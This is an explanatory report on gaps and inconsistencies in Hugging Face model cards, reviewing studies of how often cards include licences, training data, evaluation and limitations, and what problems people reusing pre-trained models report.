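# Gaps and errors in pre-trained model cards, and what they cost people who reuse the models

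## What is a model card, and what does someone reusing a model need from it?

A model card is a document that developers publish with a trained AI model to explain what the model is, how they made it, how well it works and what others may do with it. Its readers are mostly people who want to use a model they did not train. Training a large model is expensive, so engineers commonly start from a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained and published for others to use or adapt. They usually find it on a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026).

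Many of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of most open foundation models release neither the training code nor the data. Anyone who downloads such a model therefore depends heavily on what its developers chose to write down.

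### What comes with a download

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. The weights, the numbers that training produced, take up most of the space. Software can't use them without a description of the network's shape, which is in the configuration file, config.json. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce this file from a small chatbot, bigjoedata/rockchatbot, which specifies 12 layers, 12 attention heads, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and room for 1,024 tokens of input. The file also contains the name microsoft/DialoGPT-small, presumably the model that the chatbot's maker started from.

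According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the software uses the configuration file to select the right type of model, creates that model with random weights, and then replaces them with the trained ones. If the configuration file is missing or does not fit, loading often fails, even if the trained weights are good.

A language model also needs its tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered units (tokens) the model reads. One file in the repository holds the tokenizer's vocabulary; another, according to Hugging Face, holds the special tokens and the longest input the model can accept. Chat models also need a chat template, which sets out the exact format and special markers the model expects in a conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models made by further training Mistral-7B. One expects a pair of instruction markers around each user message, and the other expects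 a marker naming the speaker. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a post on why the feature exists, says that when the template wasn't stored with the tokenizer, users had to find the format and code it by hand, and a mistake was a "silent error" that produced no failure message.

The model card is the repository's README.md, a text file that begins with machine-readable metadata such as the licence, datasets and base model. The software that runs the model doesn't need the card's prose, so a person can fetch and run a model with a line or two of code without ever opening the card. A bad card therefore won't stop a model from loading, unlike a bad configuration file, which often will.

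### The main forms of reuse

Some people run a model as they found it, but many change it first. Hugging Face has labels for four common kinds of change. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data for a particular task. Adapter methods train only a small set of parameters and leave nearly all of the model's own weights fixed. Quantization reduces the numerical precision of the weights, such as from 16 bits to 4, so the model needs less memory. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, to blend their abilities. Ajibode and colleagues also list rarer methods, such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

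The model someone starts from is the base model, and the model they make from it is a derived model, which they often publish in a new repository with a new card. Other people then build on the derived model. A quantized copy of a merge of two fine-tuned models has at least four models behind it, and the person who downloads the copy relies on the notes of everyone who made one of them. A model's lineage is the chain of models and datasets it came from.

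### From Google's proposal to the README

The idea of a model card predates most of this model reuse. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), a team mostly at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, mainly out of concern about fairness. Systematic errors in commercial models had come to light only after the models were in use and the people affected had spoken up. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that give a part's performance under different test conditions, but no standard equivalent existed for models.

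Mitchell and colleagues therefore proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections. They filled in two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What belongs in it | In the smile-detector card |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
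| Intended Use | Intended uses and users, and uses out of scope | Fun or assistive applications; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting named as relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
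| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, reasons for the choice, preprocessing | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training Data | The same for training data where possible, or at least its distribution over groups | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Errors by age and gender; wrongly predicted smiles much more common for older men |
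| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks, harms, mitigations | Faces of public figures only; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Anything left over, including further tests needed | No data on race or skin type; gender recorded as binary |

The smile detector's makers fine-tuned it from a network already trained for face recognition, but their card does not name that network or the data behind it, and it gives no licence. These omissions matter little to a reader checking whether the detector is fair to older men, but they matter a good deal to someone who wants to build on it. The nine sections include prompts for a licence, a version and training parameters, but none for the base model or for the hardware and software that a model needs. Mitchell and colleagues listed fine-tuning and combining models among the decisions a card might inform, but they wrote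 mainly for people who had to judge a finished model.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. It describes cards as unlikely to be standardized enough soon to prevent misleading ones, whether intentional or not, and recommends outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

Hugging Face adopted the proposal but changed the card from a short report to a README with a metadata header. Mitchell later co-wrote the company's *Model Card Guidebook* (2022), which came with an updated template. *Building a model card*, a lesson in Hugging Face's online course, credits the Google paper and urges authors to fill in as much as they can, but adds that a model can be published without a card. The site also doesn't check the cards that authors do supply. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and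 colleagues, 2022) observes that the site displays each model's README under the label "Model Card" whatever the file contains.

The site relies more on a card's metadata than on its prose. In the course's example, the metadata header for camembert-base, a language model, lists French, the MIT licence and a dataset named OSCAR. The site uses these entries to let people find the model by language, show them the licence and link the dataset. Another field, the task, determines which demonstration tool appears on the page. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* acknowledges that the header and the text below it overlap, so an author who corrects the licence in only one place leaves a card that contradicts itself.

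### Three things a reuser needs to establish

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) group what engineers reusing a model want to know about it into provenance (where the model came from), reproducibility (whether anyone can get its reported results again) and portability (whether it will run somewhere else). They took these three headings from earlier research and filled them in from interviews.

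Provenance means being able to trace a model's lineage. The engineers wanted details of the datasets and architecture, training logs, and a table of performance. Most of this belongs in Mitchell and colleagues' Model Details and Training Data sections. On Hugging Face, the base-model and datasets fields hold the core information, and the text has space for the developers, the paper and a description of the training data. The base-model field is somewhat imprecise, though, because it names a repository whose contents can change. Users can load a model at one fixed revision, but the field's documented format has no place to record which revision an author started from.

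Versions of the same model can differ a lot. Mitchell and colleagues' other example card covers two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one performed considerably more evenly. If a derived model's author names the base model but not the version, readers can't tell whether it was built on a version with a flaw like this.

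Jiang and colleagues take reproducibility to mean getting the same accuracy and speed from a pre-trained model as reported in its paper or source code, or by its makers. Read strictly, that requires repeating the test but not the training. The engineers wanted the means to repeat both, including training scripts, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), hardware details and a ready-made copy of the software environment. The matching model card fields are the training procedure and preprocessing for the training, and the test data, metrics and results for the test.

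A score helps very little without details of how it was measured. An example in Hugging Face's documentation lists a score of 64.59 for the model Yi-34B on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a test of school science questions. It also records that the prompt included 25 solved examples, and it names the public leaderboard the score came from. Without the number of examples, someone who repeated the test and got a different score could not tell whether the model or the test had changed.

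Portability has the longest list: hardware requirements, speed, quantized versions, supported software frameworks, fine-tuning instructions, an estimate of running costs, and the licence. The licence is on the list because a company cannot ship a model whose licence forbids commercial use, however well it runs. Authors can enter the licence and the software library in the metadata. The rest goes into the text, and Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has headings for hardware, software, downstream use and starter code. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* also advises authors to test their code examples in a clean environment and to document how a quantized version's performance differs from the original's. Chat format, which has no separate heading in the template, also belongs under portability, since a model that works in one program can fail in another that arranges the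 conversation differently.

The same template marks the base model, the training procedure and the technical specifications as optional, so an author can leave out all three and still follow it.

### Gaps and inconsistencies

A documentation gap is information that a reuser needs but the card does not give, so what counts as a gap depends on the reuser. Missing training logs are a serious gap for a researcher trying to repeat the training, but not for someone who wants a smaller copy of the model for a laptop. A heading with only a placeholder under it is also a gap. Such gaps are easy to produce because Hugging Face offers a button that fills a new README with placeholders.

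A documentation inconsistency is a statement in the card that conflicts with the model's files, another document or the model's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues similarly distinguish missing details from discrepancies, although their discrepancies are mainly differences between claimed and actual performance. Readers who see that a licence is missing know to ask about it, but they have no reason to question one that is wrong.

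Inconsistencies come in four kinds, according to what the card conflicts with. A single invented chat model, Heron-7B, can supply an example of each.

A model card can contradict the model's files. In an invented example, the card for a model called Heron lists an input limit of 32,000 tokens, but the configuration file sets it at 8,192. Anyone can find this mismatch by opening both files, and a program could check for it automatically. The configuration file usually determines how the model runs, because the software reads that file and not the card.

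A model card can conflict with a paper or with information about the base model. For example, the card for Heron, an invented model, reports 71% on a reasoning test, but its author copied that number from a paper about a larger version of Heron. The reuser has to find the paper and work out exactly which model the score is for. Another mismatch of this kind occurs when the card names one base model and the paper names another.

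A model card can contradict the model's licence. In an invented example, the metadata in Heron's card gives the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, while the licence file in its repository permits research only. Some developers also publish an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden or restricted uses. Chae and colleagues treat the card, policy and licence as separate layers because they do different jobs and can conflict.

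A model card can contradict how the model behaves. For example, the card for an invented model called Heron might describe it as fluent in English and Welsh, when it actually answers Welsh questions in English. Readers can only discover this by running the model. If the disputed claim is a test score, they also have to run the model under the original test conditions, so an inconsistency can stay hidden when the evaluation section leaves those conditions out.

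## How much information is missing from model cards?

Gaps are easier to count than inconsistencies because a program can check a card for missing sections without running the model or knowing anything about it. Several groups of researchers have done this on Hugging Face since 2022, and their results differ widely. Their figures for the share of models with a card, for example, range from 40% to nearly 100%. The results differ mostly because the groups counted different models and accepted different things as documentation.

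### How many models have a card?

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) examined all 55,280 models on Hugging Face in July 2022 and found that only 21,902 (39.62%) had a card with any content. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards in 32,111 of 74,970 repositories three months later (42.8%), although the paper also gives the figure as 44.2%.

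These low figures understate how common cards are among the models people actually use. In Liang and colleagues' data, models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads. In *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, Schölzel (2024) found a card in just under 90% of repositories with at least three likes, a low threshold.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) again counted every model, 1.86 million in all, and found cards for 67.04%, well above the 2022 figures. Some of the growth probably comes from software that writes a card whenever someone trains a model, since about 30% of derived models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues also report that nearly every model with a known parent or child has a card. But authors normally declare the base model in the card's metadata, so a derived model without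 a card would mostly appear to have no relatives and be left out of this count.

At the popular end, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on 11 January 2026 and found cards for all but two.

| Date of data | Models counted | Share with a card | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | All 55,280 | 39.6%, ignoring empty cards | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues |
| October 2022 | All 74,970 | 42.8% | Liang and colleagues |
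| September 2023 | Those with at least three likes | Just under 90% | Schölzel |
| 2025 | All 1.86 million | 67.0% | Laufer and colleagues |
| January 2026 | The 500 most downloaded | 99.6% | Chae and colleagues |

Someone choosing a popular model will almost always find a card, but it may be very short. The median card in Laufer and colleagues' data has 238 words, and the shortest has 11 characters. The mean is 436 words, but a few enormous files inflate it, including one of about 2.8 million words.

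Cards for derived models are about half as long as those for the models they came from. Some of this shortening is harmless, because someone who fine-tunes a model can reasonably leave the architecture description to the original card.

### What do the cards contain?

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 cards by hand. Two of them sorted each card's sections under the headings from Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal and noted whether the text fitted the heading. They found a section on model details in 93.7% of the cards, on training data in 57.7%, and on intended use in 52.4%.

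Many of these sections were empty. In 31% of the cards, the intended-use heading had nothing under it, and only about 21% had any text there. For training data, 27.5% had text. Counting headings alone would have given figures about twice as high.

Only 6.9% of the cards had a section on metrics, and only one of the 378 had a section on ethical considerations. A model that writes tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president, was among those without one. That count probably understates how often authors discuss risks, because Liang and colleagues found limitations sections in 17.4% of cards only three months later. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues added five categories for sections that Mitchell and colleagues' headings didn't cover, and they presumably put some discussion of risks there.

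Liang and colleagues used a program to search all 32,111 cards for keywords typical of each section, such as variants of "CO2" for the environmental section. They then compared the full set with the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
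| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The top 100 cards were also longer, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for the full set, but fewer than half had an evaluation section.

A card can have the right section and still lack the information a reuser needs. Liang and colleagues ran a topic model, a program that groups sentences by theme, on four of the sections. Only 26.9% of evaluation sections contained sentences about results. Since just 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section, only about 4% of all cards had one with such sentences. The true share of cards that report results is probably higher, because a program that works on sentences can easily miss a table of scores. Among training sections, 39.5% gave hyperparameters and 32.7% described the training data.

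The content of limitations sections varied a lot with popularity. In the top 100, 89.2% of limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not for production use, compared with 11.6% across all cards. Only about half of the top 100's limitations sections discussed limits of the data or model. In one useful example, the author warned that the model ignores anything after the first 1,024 tokens of a text, so a summary may leave out the end.

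These are percentages of cards, and many cards have the same author. The 32,111 cards came from 6,392 accounts, an average of about five each, and software had written parts of some of them. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 matched text that two of Hugging Face's automatic training tools insert. One widely used tool or prolific uploader can therefore shift a rate considerably. Schölzel excluded one user, TheBloke, because that account had published a very large number of quantized language models.

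Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, got much higher figures from 100 Hugging Face cards. They graded each card's coverage of 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards at least mentioned architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% mentioned bias and out-of-scope uses. Only about 20% mentioned interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's inner workings.

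The 90% for evaluation metrics is far higher than the 15.4% that Liang and colleagues found for evaluation sections, probably in part because of which cards were chosen. Mamirov and colleagues describe their 100 cards as diverse but don't explain how they picked them, and a set of well-known models would score far above the average repository. The results also differ because Mamirov and colleagues graded topics, while Liang and colleagues looked for sections. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation, so a search based on a list of keywords would probably miss some.

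Their higher figures also count topics that a card only mentions. Cards often mentioned safety, bias and limitations without giving any detail, but they usually described architecture and metrics properly.

Mamirov and colleagues then used language models to score the public documentation of 50 models, some of them closed. The leading laboratories earned about 80% of the available points, while most other providers scored below 60%. The search covered technical reports, blog posts and code repositories as well as model cards, so the scores don't measure model cards alone.

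### The 500 most-downloaded models

Popular models ought to have the best documentation, since they have the most readers and often a company behind them. Chae and colleagues examined 500 popular models. Of these, 425 (85.0%) stated an explicit licence, 376 (75.2%) had what they call safety-specific fields, and 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

The safety figure is almost certainly too high. It appears to rest on a search for keywords from a list of AI risks by NIST, the US standards institute. Some keywords, such as "malware" and "weapon", clearly relate to safety, but others, such as "capabilities", "availability" and "environment", are common words in model cards. A card that advertises a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count as discussing safety.

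The results by category suggest that this happened often. The word "capabilities" counts toward the two most common categories, information security (288 models) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256 models). It seems unlikely that half of all popular model cards discuss chemical or nuclear weapons. Harmful bias came third with 183 models, and "bias" is also ambiguous because it is the name for a kind of parameter in a neural network.

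Chae and colleagues found that cards that did address safety often relied on broad warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content. Reusers can't learn from such a warning what the developers tested, what went wrong or under which conditions. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way that another model had generated their training data or supplied feedback during training.

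The share of models with a use policy depends on whether the count includes policies that neither the card nor the licence mentions. Chae and colleagues excluded them, which left out Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, 19.2% of the 500. Including it would roughly double the share, to about 40%. The stricter count seems right for judging cards, because someone who reads only the card and licence wouldn't learn that the policy exists.

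Chae and colleagues also tested whether more popular models have deeper documentation, which they measured by the number of governance-related keywords in the card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, and Qwen cards contained few. When a program arranged all 500 cards by the similarity of their text, several clusters matched particular developers.

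This seems to conflict with the 2022 finding that top cards are longer and fuller, mostly because the two studies made different comparisons. Liang and colleagues compared the top 100 models with everything on the site, including thousands that hardly anyone downloads, while the 2026 survey covered only very popular models. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because Liang and colleagues also found longer cards in the top 100 than in the top 1,000 (521 words against 384). Practice may have changed in three years, or keyword counts may be a worse measure of depth than length is. Either way, download counts can help a reuser avoid the emptiest cards but don't help much in choosing between two popular models.

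A high benchmark score isn't a reliable sign of thorough documentation either. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues analysed 7,902 Hugging Face projects and found that authors who documented evaluation were much more likely to also document risks. But the researchers described the 789 high performers from the site's largest competitive leaderboard as "less accountable".

### Bills of materials for 98,000 models

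The largest recent study of individual model card fields examines cards indirectly, through AI bills of materials. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and licences that went into an AI component, like the parts list for a manufactured product. OWASP, a software security foundation, offers a free program that generates one from a Hugging Face repository.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran this generator on 97,940 models. They started with records of 2.9 million models and kept those with more than 100 downloads, about 3%. Of the models they kept, 84% were for generating text.

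The generator scores each bill out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories, works out what fraction of each category is present, multiplies that fraction by the category's weight and adds up the results. Then it deducts a penalty if too many important fields are missing. Model-card documentation has the largest weight, at 30 points. Required fields, metadata, and basic facts about the component are worth 20 points each, and external references are worth 10.

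The average score was 54.3, which Erfan and colleagues call moderately complete. This overstates the completeness, because a model can get most of those points with hardly any documentation. Every bill received full marks for required fields, such as the format and serial number, which the generator fills in itself. The lowest marks in each category add up to 49.1, and a 5% penalty reduces this to 46.6, the lowest score in the study. The average was less than eight points higher. In the model-card category, the average was only 19.5% of the available marks.

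The rates for individual fields are more informative:

| Field in the bill of materials | Share of 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Type of tokenizer | 61.65% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
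| Intended use | 0.00% |

Model cards that lack one kind of information tend to lack others. Among models with both a linked paper and a declared dataset, 49.04% had some information about limitations, compared with 7.16% of models with neither. The share was 2.87% among the 18,667 models that also lacked a licence.

### Does 0.00% for intended use describe the cards or the tool?

The last row of the table can't be literally true. It would mean that none of nearly 98,000 reasonably popular models has a card that explains what the model is for. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found text under an intended-use heading in about a fifth of the cards they read in 2022. Even if only one author in a hundred had written such a section, almost a thousand of these cards would have one.

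The generator seems never to fill some model-card fields, at least in the way Erfan and colleagues ran it. Seven fields had no entries in 97,940 attempts: intended use, ethical considerations, explainability, metrics, information about training, information about the application, and use of sensitive personal data. Yet the generator found hyperparameters, which are information about training, for a quarter of the models. And when people neglect a field, a few usually still fill it in.

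This may be because licences and datasets have their own entries in a card's metadata, which software can copy. Authors explain intended use in prose, under any of dozens of headings, so a program has to interpret the text to find it. The tool's instructions, OWASP's *AIBOM Generator*, list two optional settings that might help, one that uses AI to infer extra metadata and one that summarises descriptions. Erfan and colleagues describe giving the program a model's name and an output location, and mention neither setting. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists better field checks and better automatic extraction among the improvements the project's developers are still working on.

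Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 bills by hand, but against the generator's own score reports, so they could tell whether they had recorded the scores correctly but not whether the generator had missed something in a card.

The tool, not gaps in the cards, therefore almost certainly caused the 0.00%. This is an inference from the pattern of results, which someone could check by reading the extraction code or comparing a few dozen bills with their cards. The figure still matters to anyone who relies on these bills, because a company that screens models by reading the bills automatically would learn nothing about intended use, even if the cards explained it well.

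The 0.22% figure for meaningful descriptions is similarly doubtful. The generator put a description in nearly every bill, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text. If the cards themselves had so few meaningful descriptions, the typical Hugging Face card could hardly have reached 238 words. The energy figure is doubtful too. Liang and colleagues and Schölzel both found environmental information in at least 2% of cards, roughly a hundred times the rate in the bills, although they searched mainly for carbon emissions rather than energy use.

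The 16.74% for limitations is more believable because it is close to the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found in 2022 and the 15–20% that Schölzel found for risk sections in 2023. The three figures cover different sets of models, and all come from automatic searches that probably miss some discussion under unusual headings. Still, all three searches used different programs and gave figures below one in five.

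### Which fields do authors usually fill in?

Model cards usually include the model's name, architecture and licence, and something about training. They much less often include where the model fails or how well it performed. The table combines the more trustworthy figures, with a range where the studies disagree.

| Information | How often it is there |
|---|---|
| Model details | Usually: 94% of cards in the hand-read sample |
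| Licence | Usually: 73% of models with over 100 downloads, 85% of the top 500 |
| Something about training | Usually: 74% of cards, though often only settings |
| Training data | Often missing: described in 27.5% of the hand-read sample, datasets named for 39% of models with over 100 downloads |
| Intended use | Usually missing: text in about 21% of the hand-read sample |
| Acceptable use policy | Usually missing: 21% of the top 500 |
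| Evaluation | Disputed: a section in 15% of all cards and 47% of the top 100, but metrics in over 90% of the 100 cards in the *AI Transparency Atlas* |
| Limitations | Usually missing: 17% of all cards, 39% of the top 100 |
| Safety risk assessment | Usually missing: about 10% of models with over 100 downloads |
| Environmental impact | Almost always missing: 2% of all cards, 9% of the top 100 |

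The table leaves out the chat format, the revision of the base model and the number of examples in a test prompt. Reusers need all three, but these researchers didn't report how many cards specify them. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues note that Hugging Face cards lack categories for versioning, so most cards probably omit the revision.

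## What problems do people who reuse models report?

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who reuse models, and read the questions they post online, to learn which of these gaps cause them trouble in practice. Almost every engineer Jiang and colleagues interviewed had run into poor documentation, but only about one in ten online questions is mainly about it.

### Interviews with twelve experienced users

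Jiang and colleagues published their interviews in 2023. Their August 2022 copy of Hugging Face held about 63,000 models, far fewer than the site has today. When they recruited, the site listed 18,348 users, 690 of whom had paid PRO accounts. The researchers ranked PRO users and regular users separately by how many models they had uploaded and wrote to the top 50 in each group. Twelve people replied, nine of them PRO users, and each gave a 30- to 45-minute interview. The interviewees had uploaded between 4 and 2,500 models each. Seven worked at small organisations, and all 12 rated their own deep-learning skill as intermediate or expert.

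They chose models in similar ways, and Jiang and colleagues condensed their accounts into four stages:

1. Reusability assessment. The engineer sets out what the task requires, including inputs, outputs, speed, size and licence, and decides whether to reuse a model at all.
2. Model selection. The engineer picks an architecture and then a particular model that uses it. Most of the 12 took popularity as a sign that other people trusted a model.
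3. Downstream evaluation. The engineer downloads one or more candidates, usually fine-tunes them, and compares them on the real task.
4. Model deployment. The engineer moves the chosen model to the hardware and software where it will run.

If a candidate model fails, an engineer can go back and pick another. Jiang and colleagues found that engineers reusing pre-trained models did this more than earlier researchers had reported for ordinary software packages.

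Eleven of the 12 engineers had encountered inadequate documentation or discrepancies within it. The complaints mainly concerned the third stage of reuse, when the engineer has already downloaded a model and started adapting it. Reusers need the card at every stage, however, including the first, for the licence, and the last, for the hardware requirements.

Ten of the 12 people mentioned missing details, including datasets, licences and information about robustness. Two found the performance of published models unclear. Four wanted to know more about the training data because, as one put it, "different authors process data differently". Another couldn't find clear instructions for running a model on several graphics processors (GPUs).

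Nine of the 12 had found that a model's actual accuracy or speed often differed from what its authors claimed. One engineer said that "some of the models are over-promising". Another complained of misnamed models and said that "sometimes the provided scripts are broken". Three mentioned security or privacy problems, and one said models were hard to find.

When Jiang and colleagues checked the site, even the ninth most downloaded model, a language model called SpanBERT with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no model card.

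The figure of 11 in 12 can't be used to estimate how often documentation fails, because these people were among the site's heaviest uploaders and had presumably tried many models, so most of them would have met a bad card sooner or later. The interviewers had also planned to ask about trust and possible discrepancies, which may have prompted some of the complaints. The interviews do show that skill doesn't protect people from these problems. Engineers with this much experience are less likely than beginners to blame a card for their own confusion.

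### What do people ask on a model's own page?

Each model on Hugging Face has a discussion board where anyone can ask its authors and other users questions. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the questions people post on these boards about language models and about multimodal models, which also handle images, audio or video.

The researchers began with 1,280 models that ranked high for likes, downloads or recent attention. Only 60 had at least 50 discussion threads. After checking those by hand, the researchers kept 21 text models and 17 multimodal ones. These had 3,630 usable threads, from which they drew 331 at random for each type, 662 in all. Two people labelled the threads by topic, using more than one label if a thread covered several topics. Their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 no better than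 chance).

| Topic | Text models | Multimodal models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to download the model | 69 | 16 | 85 |
| Calling the model from code | 21 | 40 | 61 |
| Deployment | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Output quality | 7 | 46 | 53 |
| Fine-tuning | 21 | 28 | 49 |
| Requests for a DOI, a permanent identifier for citations | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Documentation | 17 | 26 | 43 |
| Example code | 12 | 17 | 29 |
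| GPU and memory use | 13 | 14 | 27 |

Documentation ranked seventh and example code eighth, and together they account for at most 72 threads, or 11% of the sample. Liu and colleagues put the two in one group, and ranking by groups of related topics changes the order. Access and licensing comes first with 137 labels, followed by calling or deploying a model with 121. Documentation, combined with example code, ties for third with the models' core capabilities, at 72 labels each.

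Some of the other topics also rank higher because of a few models. Most of the threads about permission concerned Meta's Llama models, which people must apply to download. Some applicants had waited for days, and one complained of being rejected without a reason. A single image-editing model accounts for 31 of the 53 threads about output quality. Both topics might rank differently in another set of 38 models.

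Some of the documentation complaints were about basic errors in example code. One user reported that the example code in a model's README didn't work. Another copied the code exactly and got an error about dimensions, meaning the data had the wrong shape for the model. The same example also misspelled "import requests" as "import request", an error that is enough to stop a Python program and would have shown up the first time someone ran the example on a clean machine.

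Missing instructions for preparing images caused failures too. A vision model typically takes images of a certain size and pixel scaling, and users who have to guess these settings can easily get them wrong. Other people wanted instructions for a particular task. One asked how to get a Mistral model's output as it was generated, and added "Example needed."

The count of 72 probably leaves out some threads that better documentation could have prevented. One user tried to run Mistral-7B in the recommended way and failed because Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, did not yet support the model's architecture. A note on the card about the required version might have prevented the failure. Another 23 threads dealt with prompts and templates, including one from a user whose own template produced only curt answers such as "28 Kilometer". About half of the 12 threads on benchmarks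 came from people who couldn't reproduce a published score. The documentation label also covers simple questions about a model, though, and some people who asked them may not have read the card.

Liu and colleagues required each model to have at least 50 threads, which limited their sample to busy, well-known models, mostly from large companies. Less popular models tend to have emptier cards, so this sample can't show how much trouble the worst cards cause.

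### Is the model card to blame?

Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that they say found complete cards for only about 52% of Hugging Face models. The number seems to come from *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024), which counted models with any card and did not check whether the cards were complete. In June 2023, 125,419 of 239,422 models (52.4%) had a card. That share falls between the shares from the 2022 and 2025 counts of cards on the whole site.

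Taraghi and colleagues coded the problems in 455 topics from 2020 to 2023 on Hugging Face's general forum, which is separate from the boards on model pages. They looked for causes only in the 72 topics where the person asking had accepted an answer, and traced nine of these (12.5%) to a lack of documentation.

Nine of the 72 topics, or one in eight, fall in a category that covers documentation Hugging Face writes for its own libraries and services, not the cards that come with models. This share therefore doesn't measure how often bad model cards cause problems. Nine cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 72 topics were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 22%.

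In the same forum data, about 6.7% of all the problems involved difficulty understanding what a model was or did, which is closer to what a model card is meant to address. Better cards would presumably help some of these people, but not all. Gaps in the user's own knowledge of programming or theory made up 26.4% of the causes that Taraghi and colleagues identified. The forum's largest section, for beginners, has about seven times as many topics as the intermediate section, so its users differ greatly from the engineers in the interviews.

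People on the forum also had little chance of an answer from the person who made the model they were using. Only 3.1% of the 73,664 usernames that had published models appeared on the forum, so for most models, users with questions had to rely on the documentation or on other forum users.

Two other groups of researchers studied GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems as "issues". In *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) read 840 issues about reused models in 31 software projects, such as a face-swapping program and a tool for tagging medical text. They identified 915 problems, 115 of which concerned information or documentation. More than half of the 115 were how-to questions, often about using a custom model with the project's software. Another 26 involved missing or inaccurate documentation, and ten involved tutorials. The remaining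 18 included requests for the original training settings, training scripts and lists of supported models. These requests come closest to what a model card should contain, but most of the 115 problems concerned the project's own instructions.

Banyongrakkul and colleagues also found that issues about reused models took longer to close than other issues in the same projects, averaging 40 days compared with 26. This is only weak evidence that poor documentation contributed. Issues about training and evaluating models took longest, at 202 days on average, and these jobs are slow even with good instructions. The overall difference is also only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

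*Demystifying Issues, Causes and Solutions in LLM Open-Source Projects* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 994 closed issues from 15 popular projects that use language models, including the programming framework LangChain. Documentation was the main problem in 4.7% of them. These included 13 issues about missing documentation, 12 about errors in the content and 11 about outdated material, so almost half of the documentation issues concerned information that was present but wrong or out of date. A user of FastChat, a project for running and testing chat models, posted screenshots of two documents with different evaluation results and asked "which one is correct".

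| Source | What the researchers counted | Share about documentation | Whose documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 781 topic labels on 662 threads | 9.2% | Mostly the models' own |
| Taraghi and colleagues | 737 problems in 455 forum topics | 8.1% | Largely Hugging Face's |
| Banyongrakkul and colleagues | 915 problems in 840 issues | 12.6% | Mostly that of the software projects |
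| Cai and colleagues | 994 issues, one problem each | 4.7% | That of the software projects |

Only the first row deals mainly with models' own documentation, so the four shares do not measure the same thing and averaging them would be wrong.

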